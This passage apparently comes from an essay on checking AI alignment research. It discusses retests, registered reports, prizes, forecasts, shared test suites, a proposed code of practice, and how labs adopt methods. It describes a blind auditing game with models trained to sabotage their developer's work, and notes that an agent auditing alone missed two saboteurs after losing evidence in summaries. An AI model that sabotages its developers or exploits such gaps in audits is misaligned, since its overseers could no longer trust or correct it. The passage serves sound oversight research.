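Funders may have good reasons to prefer new work. They want to attract people from other fields, and an economist or mathematician is unlikely to join to rerun somebody else's experiment. They can also hope that method papers will test earlier methods along the way, as papers on sparse autoencoders did for linear probes, but that happens only when an old method is a convenient baseline. Funders could easily set some money aside for retests. Navaie suggests that they spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Five percent of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have been $2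 million, enough for more than 300 retests at the cost assumed above.

A funder could also retest randomly chosen alignment papers to estimate the share whose gains hold up. With 50 papers, the estimate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Nobody has such an estimate for the field, even though much of the argument about volume depends on it.

### Other ways to encourage checking

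A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its plan, before the results are known, so the researchers have no reason to hide a failure. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas. For alignment, the main drawback is delay, since reviewing the plan could take months and the models might be out of date by the end. Reviewers could also miss a weak baseline in the plan. A simpler option is to post a dated plan online before the final runs, though nobody then has to publish the result.

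Prizes for refuting a paper would pay people to look for faults that authors have little reason to find. AISI's game and the re-test of twelve published defences both suggest that determined opponents find many. But a prize only for refutations would have the same bias as a conference track for them, and would encourage people to attack whichever famous paper looks weakest. Organisers would also have to decide whether shrinking a gain from five points to two counts as a refutation.

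Forecasts take less work because most papers never need a test. When Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, 13 held up, and traders in a prediction market had expected almost the same share. Alignment researchers may forecast less accurately, given how little those in the *TASTE* study agreed before discussion. Someone also has to run some of the replications so that accurate forecasters can be rewarded. In the two-stage example, forecasts that raised the signal's correlation with quality from 0.3 to 0.5 would improve the final choice by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, because most of the gain already comes from the retests. A reader who can't run any retests would benefit much more, with the expected quality of their choice rising from 0.97 to 1.6.

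Shared test suites have the best record so far. *AuditBench* and *Pando* let a newcomer compare a tool with many others under the same conditions, and Li's code does the same for training methods. However, people start to design methods for the tests. Sheshadri's team tried to limit this by developing its tools on only 12 of the 56 models. A suite can also be wrong, as Chanin found with SAEBench, so suites need retesting too. Preferably, they would also include some secret cases that their maintainers replace from time to time.

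### Would a code of practice help?

Navaie proposes a code with eight principles, including full reporting of failures, independent verification and a list of what the researchers don't know. The requirements increase with the stakes. An exploratory paper needs little more than clear labels on its guesses, while a claim that a developer uses to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles. To discourage superficial compliance, a lottery would select important claims for outside testing.

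As a trial, Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight scored 0 for full reporting and 0 for listing uncertainties. The published averages don't support Navaie's claim that independent verification was near zero in every group of papers. The red-teaming papers scored 0, but the other three groups averaged between 0.75 and 1. A second person scored three of the papers and mostly agreed with Navaie, with a kappa of 0.79. This is encouraging but based on only 24 scores.

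The code's main weakness is that nobody knows whether papers that follow it are more likely to be right. Navaie acknowledges this and proposes checking whether high-scoring papers replicate more often than low-scoring ones. Another problem is that a laboratory that pays rivals to attack its results will publish more slowly and look worse than competitors that don't. Navaie therefore wants conferences and funders to impose the rules on everybody. They would be sensible to start with the few requirements that address known errors, such as reporting every setting tried, and leave the rest until there is evidence for them.

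### When a laboratory uses the method

When a company uses a method in its own work, it gives evidence of the method's value that is hard to fake, because it has to pay for the computing and deal with any failures. Anthropic used its auditing agents to help assess Claude 4, and one of them found unusual behaviour that the company then described publicly. A decision to do less work on a method can be just as informative, as when Google DeepMind's team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

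Developers can adopt a method before they have good evidence that it works. Anthropic had already relied on pre-release audits for several Claude models when Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the process in a blind game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do so about 3% of the time. Working alone, the agent flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when it summarized about 2,100 conversations.

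The result supports Anthropic's practice of combining a person with the agent, at least against models that don't hide what they are doing. It also shows that a company using the agent alone could have found nothing alarming in its summaries and concluded that the method worked, because a safeguard that misses rare problems looks much the same in daily use as one that has no problems to find.

Companies also choose methods for reasons other than how well they work. They tend to use methods that their own staff invented, that need little compute per request or that fit their existing code. A method for a danger that current models don't pose may have no users. Outsiders rarely learn which methods a company tried and rejected, or how well it tuned them first. Funders that work with these companies, as AISI does with Anthropic and OpenAI in the Alignment Project, are well placed to ask for this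 information.
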